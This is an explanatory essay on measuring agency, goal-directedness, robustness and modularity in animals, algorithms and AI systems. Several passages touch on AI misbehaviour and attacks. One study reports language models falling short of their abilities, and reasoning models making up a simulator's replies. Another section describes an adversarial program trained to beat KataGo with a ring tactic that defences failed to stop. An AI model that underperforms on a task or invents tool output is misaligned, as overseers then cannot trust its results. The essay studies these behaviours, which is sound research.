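In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't change if someone fitted a wider pipe. They use this example to argue against methods that look only at what a system actually does, including that of Orseau and colleagues.

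Their own example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right and goes the way it chose 75% of the time, but otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it heads left, the chance is 0.3. The test works as follows:

1. Choose the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets cheese.
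2. Change how one variable affects another. For example, make the mouse slip 75% of the time, so that heading left becomes the better choice.
3. Give the mouse enough trials to discover the change, and see whether it starts heading left.
4. Break the link between position and cheese, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

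A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching the heater on as the room got colder. But if its designers had known about the wiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that, in general, a program that learned by trial and error and no longer changes fails the test, while the process that trained it passes.

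The bacterium probably fails too. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. Like the device that follows smell, it responds to a signal that usually accompanies food. If that signal started leading bacteria away from food, natural selection might eventually change the response. The population could therefore pass even if the individual cell fails.

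It is harder to say whether a coding agent adapts. Suppose the command that used to run its tests now deletes a file. The agent may read the error message and stop using the command, although its weights haven't changed. The agent has adapted if we define its policy as what it usually does when it needs to run tests, but not if we define it as a fixed rule for responding to everything in its input, because that rule is still the same.

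The test can also reveal influence that designers meant to rule out. One proposal was to reward recommender systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such a model from data on how past users reacted to recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommendations. By this test, the system could be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

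### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes or no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The investigator first chooses a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success, she builds a model that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible. She then finds the model that best predicts the system's behaviour and measures how much better its predictions are than chance.

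For a mouse choosing between two directions, with cheese equally likely to be in either, the score works out as

MEG = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of choices that lead to cheese. A mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that is always right scores 0.69, and one that turns at random scores 0. At 90%, the score is 0.37 per choice, or 3.7 over ten choices. Since *e*^3.7 is about 40, this is the same evidence as in the maze example, on a logarithmic scale.

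A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success, though they note that a minus sign would distinguish the two.

One test of the measure used a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As the agent's moves became more random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when the goal area was enlarged, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

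An investigator who doesn't know the agent's goal can search for the utility function that best predicts its behaviour. In the grid with the larger goal area, the best function's score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted those in particular. The search therefore found a narrower goal than the one the agent had.

The search is also too easy if it includes the system's own actions among the outcomes. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way would then count as maximally goal-directed, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. The score also applies only to the conditions of the test. In the ordinary maze, an animal that wants food and a device that follows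 smell would both score 0.37, and we could tell them apart only by moving the smell. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help.

### Influence without a goal

A system can't pursue a goal that it has no way of affecting, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that its MEG is then zero. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure influence by itself, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its later observations:

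empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is what the system later observes, and *I* measures in bits how much each reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the system could choose its actions.

An animal that can enter either arm of a maze and see which one it is in has an empowerment of 1 bit. If one in ten attempts to enter an arm took it into the other arm instead, its empowerment would fall to 0.53 bits. If the doors to both arms were locked, or it couldn't tell the arms apart, its empowerment would be zero.

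Empowerment doesn't depend on what the system does. A thermostat that switches its heater at random has the same empowerment as one that works properly, if both have the same heater and sensor. Empowerment therefore measures opportunity, and a system with plenty of it may have no goals.

### Do language models use their full ability?

Success at a task is a poor measure of goal-directedness, because a system may be trying hard and lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieved with what they could have achieved:

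goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm. If it builds towers of 16 cm on average, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

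Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing them separately, then gave it four larger tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks with a noisy instrument, then build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible |
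| Plan and execute | Build the two towers as well, despite some random moves and distracting text from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start |

Tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 found that most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but both appeared to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks.

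The models often fell short in measuring the blocks. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.2 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

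Longer inputs didn't explain the drop. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even when encouraged it performed well below its estimated ability.

Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, so a model that stopped measuring early could have been pursuing another goal. The formula also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the separate tests. If it takes too few readings there as well, Everitt and colleagues will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the simulator's replies. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly during 2026, so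 the rankings may not reflect current models, but the method still applies to them.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these tests require the investigator to make choices, such as which goals to list or which variables to change. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions based largely on those of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each depends on a further choice:

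- **A boundary.** When someone uses a stick to feel their way, we could count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **Being the source of one's actions.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down isn't the source of its fall, but in general the answer depends on which causes we include in the model.
- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can be described as wanting 20°C, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
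- **Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call the whole set of choices a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to such a frame. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

Relative measurements can still be objective. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Similarly, people who treat the thermostat alone as the system, and change only what the heater does, should all find that the thermostat doesn't adapt. They may get a different result if they include its designers, but they are then testing a different system. Kenton and colleagues specify exact experiments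 while accepting that their results depend on the choice of variables.

The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have a formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has one for agency. Abel and colleagues also probably go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. A frame that puts the sensor outside the thermostat makes the thermostat's switching harder to explain, which is a reason to prefer another frame. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice, as it does in Dennett's account. Investigators who claim that a system is goal-directed should specify the boundary, the candidate goals and the changes they tried.

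### Agency and learning

A system can learn without having goals. The leaky counter that could explain habituation in *Stentor* changes its response with experience, but we can predict everything it does without assuming it has goals.

Goal-directed behaviour can also occur without learning. A thermostat regulates temperature as soon as someone installs it. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. They reach the water without practice, so Orseau and colleagues' method could well classify them as agents with the goal of reaching it. Near a town, however, they often crawl towards the street lights.

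The hatchlings fail Kenton and colleagues' test for the same reason as the device that follows smell. People can sometimes pass because someone has told them what has changed, but most animals would have to learn this for themselves. An investigator who used the test to study whether agents learn better than other systems would therefore find a connection partly built into the test.

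## Measuring robustness

A claim that a system is robust has to specify which function the system keeps, under which disturbances, and how much loss is acceptable. For example, turtle hatchlings reach the sea on a dark beach but often go astray near street lights, so "hatchlings are robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "at least 90% of hatchlings head for the sea on an unlit beach, with or without a moon."

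An experiment on *E. coli* shows why it matters which function is measured. The bacterium tumbles less often when the level of an attractive chemical rises, then returns to its usual rate if the new level persists. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues varied the amount of one of the proteins involved about 50-fold. The cells still returned almost exactly to their tumbling rate from before the rise, but that rate and the time they took to return to it changed a lot with the amount of protein.

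Three similar words are easy to confuse with robustness:

- **Stability** is a tendency to return to the same state, like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A robust system may have to change its state to keep its function, as when your heart beats faster on a climb so that your muscles still get enough oxygen.
- **Resilience** is recovery after a loss. A forest that regrows after a fire is resilient, although it provided little shade in the meantime.
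- **Reliability** is doing a job consistently in the expected conditions. A torch that lights every time at home is reliable even if it would fail in the Arctic.

Some researchers use "reliability" more broadly and treat robustness as part of it.

### Kitano's measure

In 2007 the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a general measure. For a list of separate disturbances, it is

robustness = Σ (probability of the disturbance × share of performance kept)

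For disturbances that vary continuously, such as temperature, the sum becomes an integral, which is the form given in *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks*. Here are two invented varieties of wheat:

| Disturbance | Probability | Harvest A keeps | Harvest B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry spell | 0.7 | 95% | 75% |
| Heatwave | 0.2 | 60% | 75% |
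| Late frost | 0.1 | 0% | 75% |

Variety A scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.785, and B scores 0.75. On a colder farm, where the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A's score falls to 0.56 and B's stays at 0.75. If a breeder forgot about frost and gave the other two disturbances probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, A would score 0.88 and look much better than B.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A farmer who couldn't survive one lost harvest should choose B on either farm. *Control of primary metabolism by a virulence regulatory network promotes robustness*, a study of a plant pathogen, measures robustness as the share of disturbances under which performance stays above a chosen threshold, which makes the acceptable loss explicit. If the farmer needs more than 70% of a normal harvest, A meets the threshold under one of the three disturbances and B under all three.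 If 50% is enough, A meets it under two. Unlike Kitano's measure, this one ignores how likely each disturbance is.

Both measures depend on detecting when a function has been lost. *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* explains that Kitano scores performance relative to the undisturbed state. He treats a complete loss of function separately because a simple measurement can miss it. For example, an animal that can no longer regulate its temperature may still measure 37°C if the surrounding air is that warm.

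### How natural systems keep working

*E. coli* returns to its usual rate of tumbling because of feedback. The cell keeps adjusting the sensitivity of its receptors until their activity returns to its usual level. The amount of protein affects how long this takes and what the usual level is, but not whether the cell returns to it.

Redundancy means having spare copies. If one part fails 10% of the time, two independent copies will both fail only 1% of the time. But copies are rarely independent. A poison that damages one kidney, for example, will probably damage the other. Different parts that can do the same job are less likely to fail together. Yeast, for instance, responds to stresses such as high salt through a signalling pathway with two branches. *Systems biology of the modified branched Entner-Doudoroff pathway in Sulfolobus solfataricus* cites experiments in which yeast with both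 branches responded faster and more robustly than yeast engineered to have only one. A modular structure can also help by containing damage.

If removing a part changes nothing, the part may be redundant, or it may have been useless, like the ashtray in a car. *The historical nature of biological complexity* describes how Ay and Krakauer address this problem by combining two measurements, how much a part contributes while it is present and how much changes when it is removed. An aeroplane that keeps flying after losing a working engine is robust in their sense.

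Protecting a system against common disturbances can make it more vulnerable to rare ones, as with wheat variety A. According to the theory of highly optimised tolerance, complex systems tuned to common disturbances become fragile to rare ones. Kitano and colleagues applied a similar idea to diabetes, suggesting that a metabolism suited to scarce food copes badly when food is always plentiful. The trade-off applies mainly to systems that already use limited resources well, since a badly designed system can often become more robust to both common and rare disturbances at once.

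### Sorting numbers with faulty parts

A sorting algorithm puts a row of numbers in order. Normally a central program moves the numbers, and every move succeeds. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) drops both assumptions to make a simple model of how cells arrange themselves into a body.

In their version, each number in a row of 100 follows its own rule. In bubble sort, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger. In selection sort, each number's target position starts at the far left. If the number already there is larger, the two swap. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

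They then made some of the numbers faulty. A movable faulty number never starts a swap, but others can still move it, while an immovable one stays where it is. An error is any place in the final row where a number is smaller than the one before it. These are the average errors over 100 runs:

| Faulty numbers | Bubble sort, movable | Selection sort, movable | Bubble sort, immovable | Selection sort, immovable |
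|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The self-acting numbers made fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions of the same algorithms with both kinds of fault. Bubble sort was more robust to movable faults, and selection sort to immovable ones. Selection sort's average of 1.0 errors with one immovable number is about as good as possible, because no method can perfectly sort a row with one number stuck in the wrong place.

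Zhang, Goldstein and Levin regard this as a minimal form of competence. They follow the psychologist William James in treating intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and the code contains no instructions for dealing with faults. The rows also sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered, as if going around an obstacle. In bubble sort, an index of these detours rose from 0.24 with no faults to 0.37 with three, which suggests that the detours weren't just random.

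The detours are weaker evidence than they seem. They also increased with faults in the centrally controlled version of bubble sort, so they don't depend on decentralised control. Selection sort was the most robust to immovable faults but showed no clear increase in detours.

Other objections concern what the study is about. In a short forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim relays the critic Brett Hall's point that a system in which each number acts on its own is different from the original algorithm, and that simple local rules have long been known to produce surprising patterns. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ordinary sorting programs have hidden abilities, but it doesn't affect the comparison of errors. Jaeger (2023) argues, in line with the self-maintenance account of agency, that no algorithm is an agent, because its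 goals come from outside.

The experiment demonstrates robustness for one function and two kinds of fault. Whether that counts as competence depends mostly on the definition. If intelligence requires solving problems across varied and unfamiliar conditions, the experiment shows very little of it. It also involves no learning, so the thousandth run would on average have as many errors as the first.

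### How superhuman Go programs lost

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and by 2022 the freely available program KataGo was far stronger than any human.

That year Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It wasn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it easily. Its main method was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't react to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned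 the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its type of neural network with a different one. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of games against each defended program, mostly with variations on the ring.

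Kitano's measure would have given the original KataGo a score close to 1 if the probabilities had come from ordinary games, in which such rings are rare. An opponent looking for a weakness can create one in almost every game, so the probabilities depend on who is playing. Against such an opponent, the worst case is more informative than the average. The two varieties of wheat have worst cases of 0% and 75%, so ranking them by worst case reverses the original order.

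The ring also suggests that KataGo hadn't fully learned a basic rule of the game. A person who understands capture can see that a surrounded ring is at risk, however unusual its shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that gave the right answer in nearly all its training positions.

### Reliability of AI agents

Most disturbances that AI agents meet are accidental. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary variation, not deliberate attacks, in tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 simulated airline customer service requests.

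The robustness score is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The researchers made a fifth of the agents' tool calls fail, changed the format of the data the agents received, or reworded the instructions. Most models scored near 1 on the first two tests, but rewording affected some of them much more than others. It seems odd that an agent can cope with a broken tool but not with "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The reason may be that an agent can tell from an error message that something has gone wrong, but gets no such signal from a reworded request.

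The ratio can make a weak agent look good. An agent whose success rate falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, while one whose rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, even though the second agent completes more tasks in both conditions.

The researchers also ran every task five times to measure consistency. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, the formula is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

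Suppose one agent always completes eight of ten tasks and never completes the other two. Its consistency is 1 on every task. A second agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, so its consistency is 0.6² = 0.36. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the first is much easier to use because its owner can learn which two tasks not to give it. If each agent tried every task five times, the first would succeed on all five attempts for eight tasks, and the second would do so for only about three on average (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 per task).

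Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones. Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly while success rates rose a lot. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score so that a good average couldn't hide rare but serious failures. They used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and the newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were released before the strongest models of autumn 2026. The results show that ability can improve much faster than reliability, but they may not describe the latest agents.

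### Half the time and four times in five

METR's measure of AI ability shows how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026).

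METR's model assumes that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the length of the task doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 (50%) at 16 hours and 4 to 1 (80%) at about 3.1 hours, so cutting a task to about a fifth of its length quadruples the odds. If the pattern continued, the odds would be 16 to 1 (94%) at 36 minutes and 64 to 1 (98%) at 7 minutes, so someone who needed 98% reliability could depend on a "16-hour" model only for tasks of about 7 minutes or less.

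Time-horizon figures for short tasks are doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. A tenfold rise in a model's horizon is therefore much easier from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it had in May. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

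In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

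A horizon, like any claim about robustness, applies only to a particular function in particular conditions. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. We should expect a gap, because real work is messier than a test with automatic scoring. The gap is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for office work, though it doesn't show that the chart is wrong about the tasks METR used.

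### What robustness adds to learning

Abbas and colleagues list robustness and generalisation among the properties that help researchers recognise intelligent capacities in very different systems. For a system that learns, a robustness test can reveal what it learned. Suppose three programs practise 20 multiple-choice addition problems, each with four options, and the right answer always happens to be the largest:

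| Program | Practised problems | New numbers | New numbers, right answer never the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the 20 answers | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Learned to pick the largest option | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Learned to add | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing the programs on the practised problems can't distinguish them, and testing them on new problems of the same kind identifies only the first. To expose the shortcut, the investigator has to guess what it is and break the link between it and the right answer. That is difficult with a large neural network, which is one reason to train an opponent to search for weaknesses, as Wang and Gleave did.

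A pocket calculator would score the same as the third program without having learned anything, so robustness is evidence of learning only if it increased with training.

A learner can also fail at first and then recover. People who put on glasses that shift their view sideways initially miss what they reach for, but usually become accurate again after a few dozen attempts. If we tested them only once, we would either conclude that they were fragile or not see the disruption, depending on whether we tested early or late. To measure the robustness of a system that learns, we therefore need an early score, a late score, and the amount of practice in between.

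## Measuring modularity

Dividing a system into parts can stop damage from spreading, but a system can be modular in its connections without being modular in what its parts do. A company is structurally modular if most of its emails stay within a department, and functionally modular if each department does a different job. Two branches of a bank may rarely email each other and still do identical work, while the only person who does a company's legal work may email everyone. An investigator therefore has to test for each kind of modularity separately.

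The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more specifically in 1983 that perception and language depend on modules that each handle one type of input and can't draw on the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after you have measured them. *Allocating structure to function* discusses a later view, massive modularity, which extends the idea of specialised, separately modifiable modules to much more of the mind. A map of the brain's connections can't settle either claim, because both are about how the parts process information.

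### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, whose test for analogies came up earlier, wanted to explain why so many complex systems consist of parts within parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, a watchmaker has to put down what he is assembling, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted.

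Suppose the chance *p* of an interruption is 1% at each step. Adding any one part then takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*), or about 1.01, tries on average. Before each try, the watchmaker has to assemble all the earlier parts of the unit. If *S*ₖ is the expected number of steps needed to finish a unit of *k* parts, then

*S*ₖ = *T* × (*S*ₖ₋₁ + 1), which works out as *S*ₖ = (*T*ᵏ − 1) / *p*

Hora takes 10.57 steps on average to assemble a unit of ten parts. He needs 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,174 steps. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps. Saltzer (1996) gives this derivation in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, credits it to Tom Leighton, and finds that Hora is 1,973 times as fast.

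Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000. He counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average number lost when the phone rings. But nine in ten attempts succeed, and those take ten steps. This mistake roughly halved his estimate of Hora's work and so doubled his estimate of Hora's advantage.

The advantage also depends heavily on how often interruptions occur. At a 0.1% chance per step, Hora would be only about one and a half times as fast. With no interruptions, Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora has extra joins to make. Simon didn't take the exact number seriously as an estimate for evolution. He argued that complex forms can evolve much sooner if there are stable intermediate forms. This is less helpful to a designer because, as Saltzer notes, it may be very hard to pick the right division from among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

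Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. He gave the example of a building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperature is uneven, the cubicles within a room soon even out, while differences between rooms last much longer. We can predict a cubicle's temperature in the short run from its own room alone, but in the long run we also need the temperatures of the other rooms, though only their averages. An investigator can therefore test for near-decomposability by disturbing one part and recording how soon and how strongly each of the others responds.

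### Newman's *Q*

Often an investigator has only a list of connections. The usual way to measure structural modularity is then to divide the network into groups and compare the number of connections inside them with the number expected by chance. Simply looking for the division with the fewest connections between groups doesn't work, as Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, because putting everything in one group leaves none at all. His measure, for any number of groups, is

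*Q* = (1/2*m*) × Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*) × δᵢⱼ

*A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if a connection joins points *i* and *j*, and 0 if not. *k*ᵢ is the number of connections that point *i* has, and *m* is the number in the whole network. *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m* is the number we would expect between *i* and *j* if we rewired the network at random but let each point keep its number of connections. δᵢⱼ is 1 if the two points are in the same group and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds up the results for all pairs. For calculation by hand, it is easier to add up one term per group, a form that *Identifying communities from multiplex biological networks* also uses:

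*Q* = Σ (connections inside the group / *m* − (sum of the group's *k* / 2*m*)²)

Take two triangles joined by one connection, so that *m* is 7. Each triangle has three connections inside it, and its points have 2, 2 and 3 connections, which add up to 7. So

*Q* = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36

If we moved the point at one end of the connection between the triangles into the other triangle's group, *Q* would fall to 0.12. *Q* would be zero if all six points were in one group.

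Newman tried his method for finding the best division on a record of friendships in an American karate club that later split in two after a dispute. The method divided the members into exactly the two factions that formed.

But a high *Q* doesn't prove that a network has modules. If 12 people stand in a circle holding hands, nobody belongs to one cluster more than another. Yet if we cut the circle into three groups of four, *Q* is 0.42, higher than for the two triangles. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that random networks can also score well. There are so many ways to group the points that a search will find one in which, by luck, unusually many connections fall inside the groups. An investigator should therefore run the same search on random networks of the same size and density, and see whether the real network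 scores higher.

The search for the highest *Q* can also miss small, clear modules. Suppose we arrange 12 triangles in a ring, with one connection between each triangle and the next. Treating each triangle as a module gives a *Q* of 0.67, but merging them into six neighbouring pairs gives 0.71. Merging gives the higher *Q* whenever there are more than eight triangles, even though the triangles themselves haven't changed. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that the risk is greatest for modules with about √(2*m*) internal connections or fewer, which is about 100 in a network of 5,000 connections. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) points out that real networks usually contain modules of very different sizes, so many small ones may go undetected.

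### What makes networks modular

A network can work well without modules, so it isn't obvious why selection should produce them. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of small logic circuits to test one explanation. One goal was to report whether exactly one of inputs X and Y was on *and* exactly one of Z and W was on. Another goal replaced "and" with "or". Both goals require the same two sub-answers and differ only in how to combine them.

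The circuits usually didn't become modular under a constant goal, but when the goal kept switching between the two versions, they evolved a module for each sub-answer and quickly rewired the connections between modules after a switch. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* adds that even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules under a constant goal, because selection favours connections between modules if they improve performance. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a simpler mathematical model to explain why goals that change in this way can also speed up evolution.

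It is unclear how often natural environments change in this way. Researchers have reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions that evidence. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* offers an explanation that doesn't require a changing environment. The cells of a plant or animal share genes but need different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body, and modularity makes it easier to add a new pattern without disrupting the old ones.

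Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, proposed a simpler cause, which is that connections are expensive to build and maintain. They evolved networks with eight inputs, like a retina of eight pixels. A network had to report whether certain patterns were present in both the left half and the right half. In one treatment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it sometimes also favoured networks with less wiring. After 25,000 generations, Clune and colleagues compared the two. They also took networks that had solved the task perfectly, changed "both halves" to "either half" or the reverse, and counted the generations needed to adapt:

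| | Performance only | Performance and low wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Networks with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | about 223 | 12 |

The sparser networks may have done better because they had fewer connections to get right. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a penalty on wiring also produced modules within modules, as in Hora's watches, and that this hierarchy independently helped networks adapt.

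The new tasks still divided into left and right problems, so they suited the modules the networks already had. A task that required comparing pixels across the two halves would have been a harder test. The wiring penalty also raised *Q* on a task that required information from all eight pixels at once, so it can produce structural modules even when a task has no separate left and right problems.

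### Modules that don't specialise

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether structural modules specialise, using neural networks whose structure they could set exactly. Each network had two modules, and in the basic version each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd, both even or one of each. The modules could have divided the work, with each identifying its own digit and signalling to the other only whether that digit was odd or even.

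If a fraction *p* of all possible connections between two equal modules exists, then

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2 × (1 + *p*))

The maximum value of *Q* is 0.5. The modules specialised only weakly when one in ten of the possible connections was present, even though *Q* was then 0.41, a value that suggests high modularity. In an earlier version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), two of the three measures of specialisation didn't start to rise until *Q* passed 0.49, with fewer than one in a hundred of the possible connections present.

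The earlier version scored a module's specialisation by comparing its results on its own digit with its results on the other module's:

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

If a trained reader could recover a module's own digit from its activity 90% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time, the score would be 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. In the 2025 study, Béna and Goodman also measured the effect of disabling a module and how similar its activity stayed when only one digit changed. The three measures broadly agreed, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of one of them.

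Specialisation was stronger when the modules had few neurons or few connections between them, and weaker when the two digits tended to match, because a module could then use one digit to predict the other. It also changed over time. In densely connected networks, it fell sharply as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a slightly earlier measurement would have been much higher. The networks were very small and the task was artificial, but it was designed to be easy to divide. If modules with a *Q* above 0.4 hardly specialised on that task, *Q* alone is poor evidence of specialisation in a brain.

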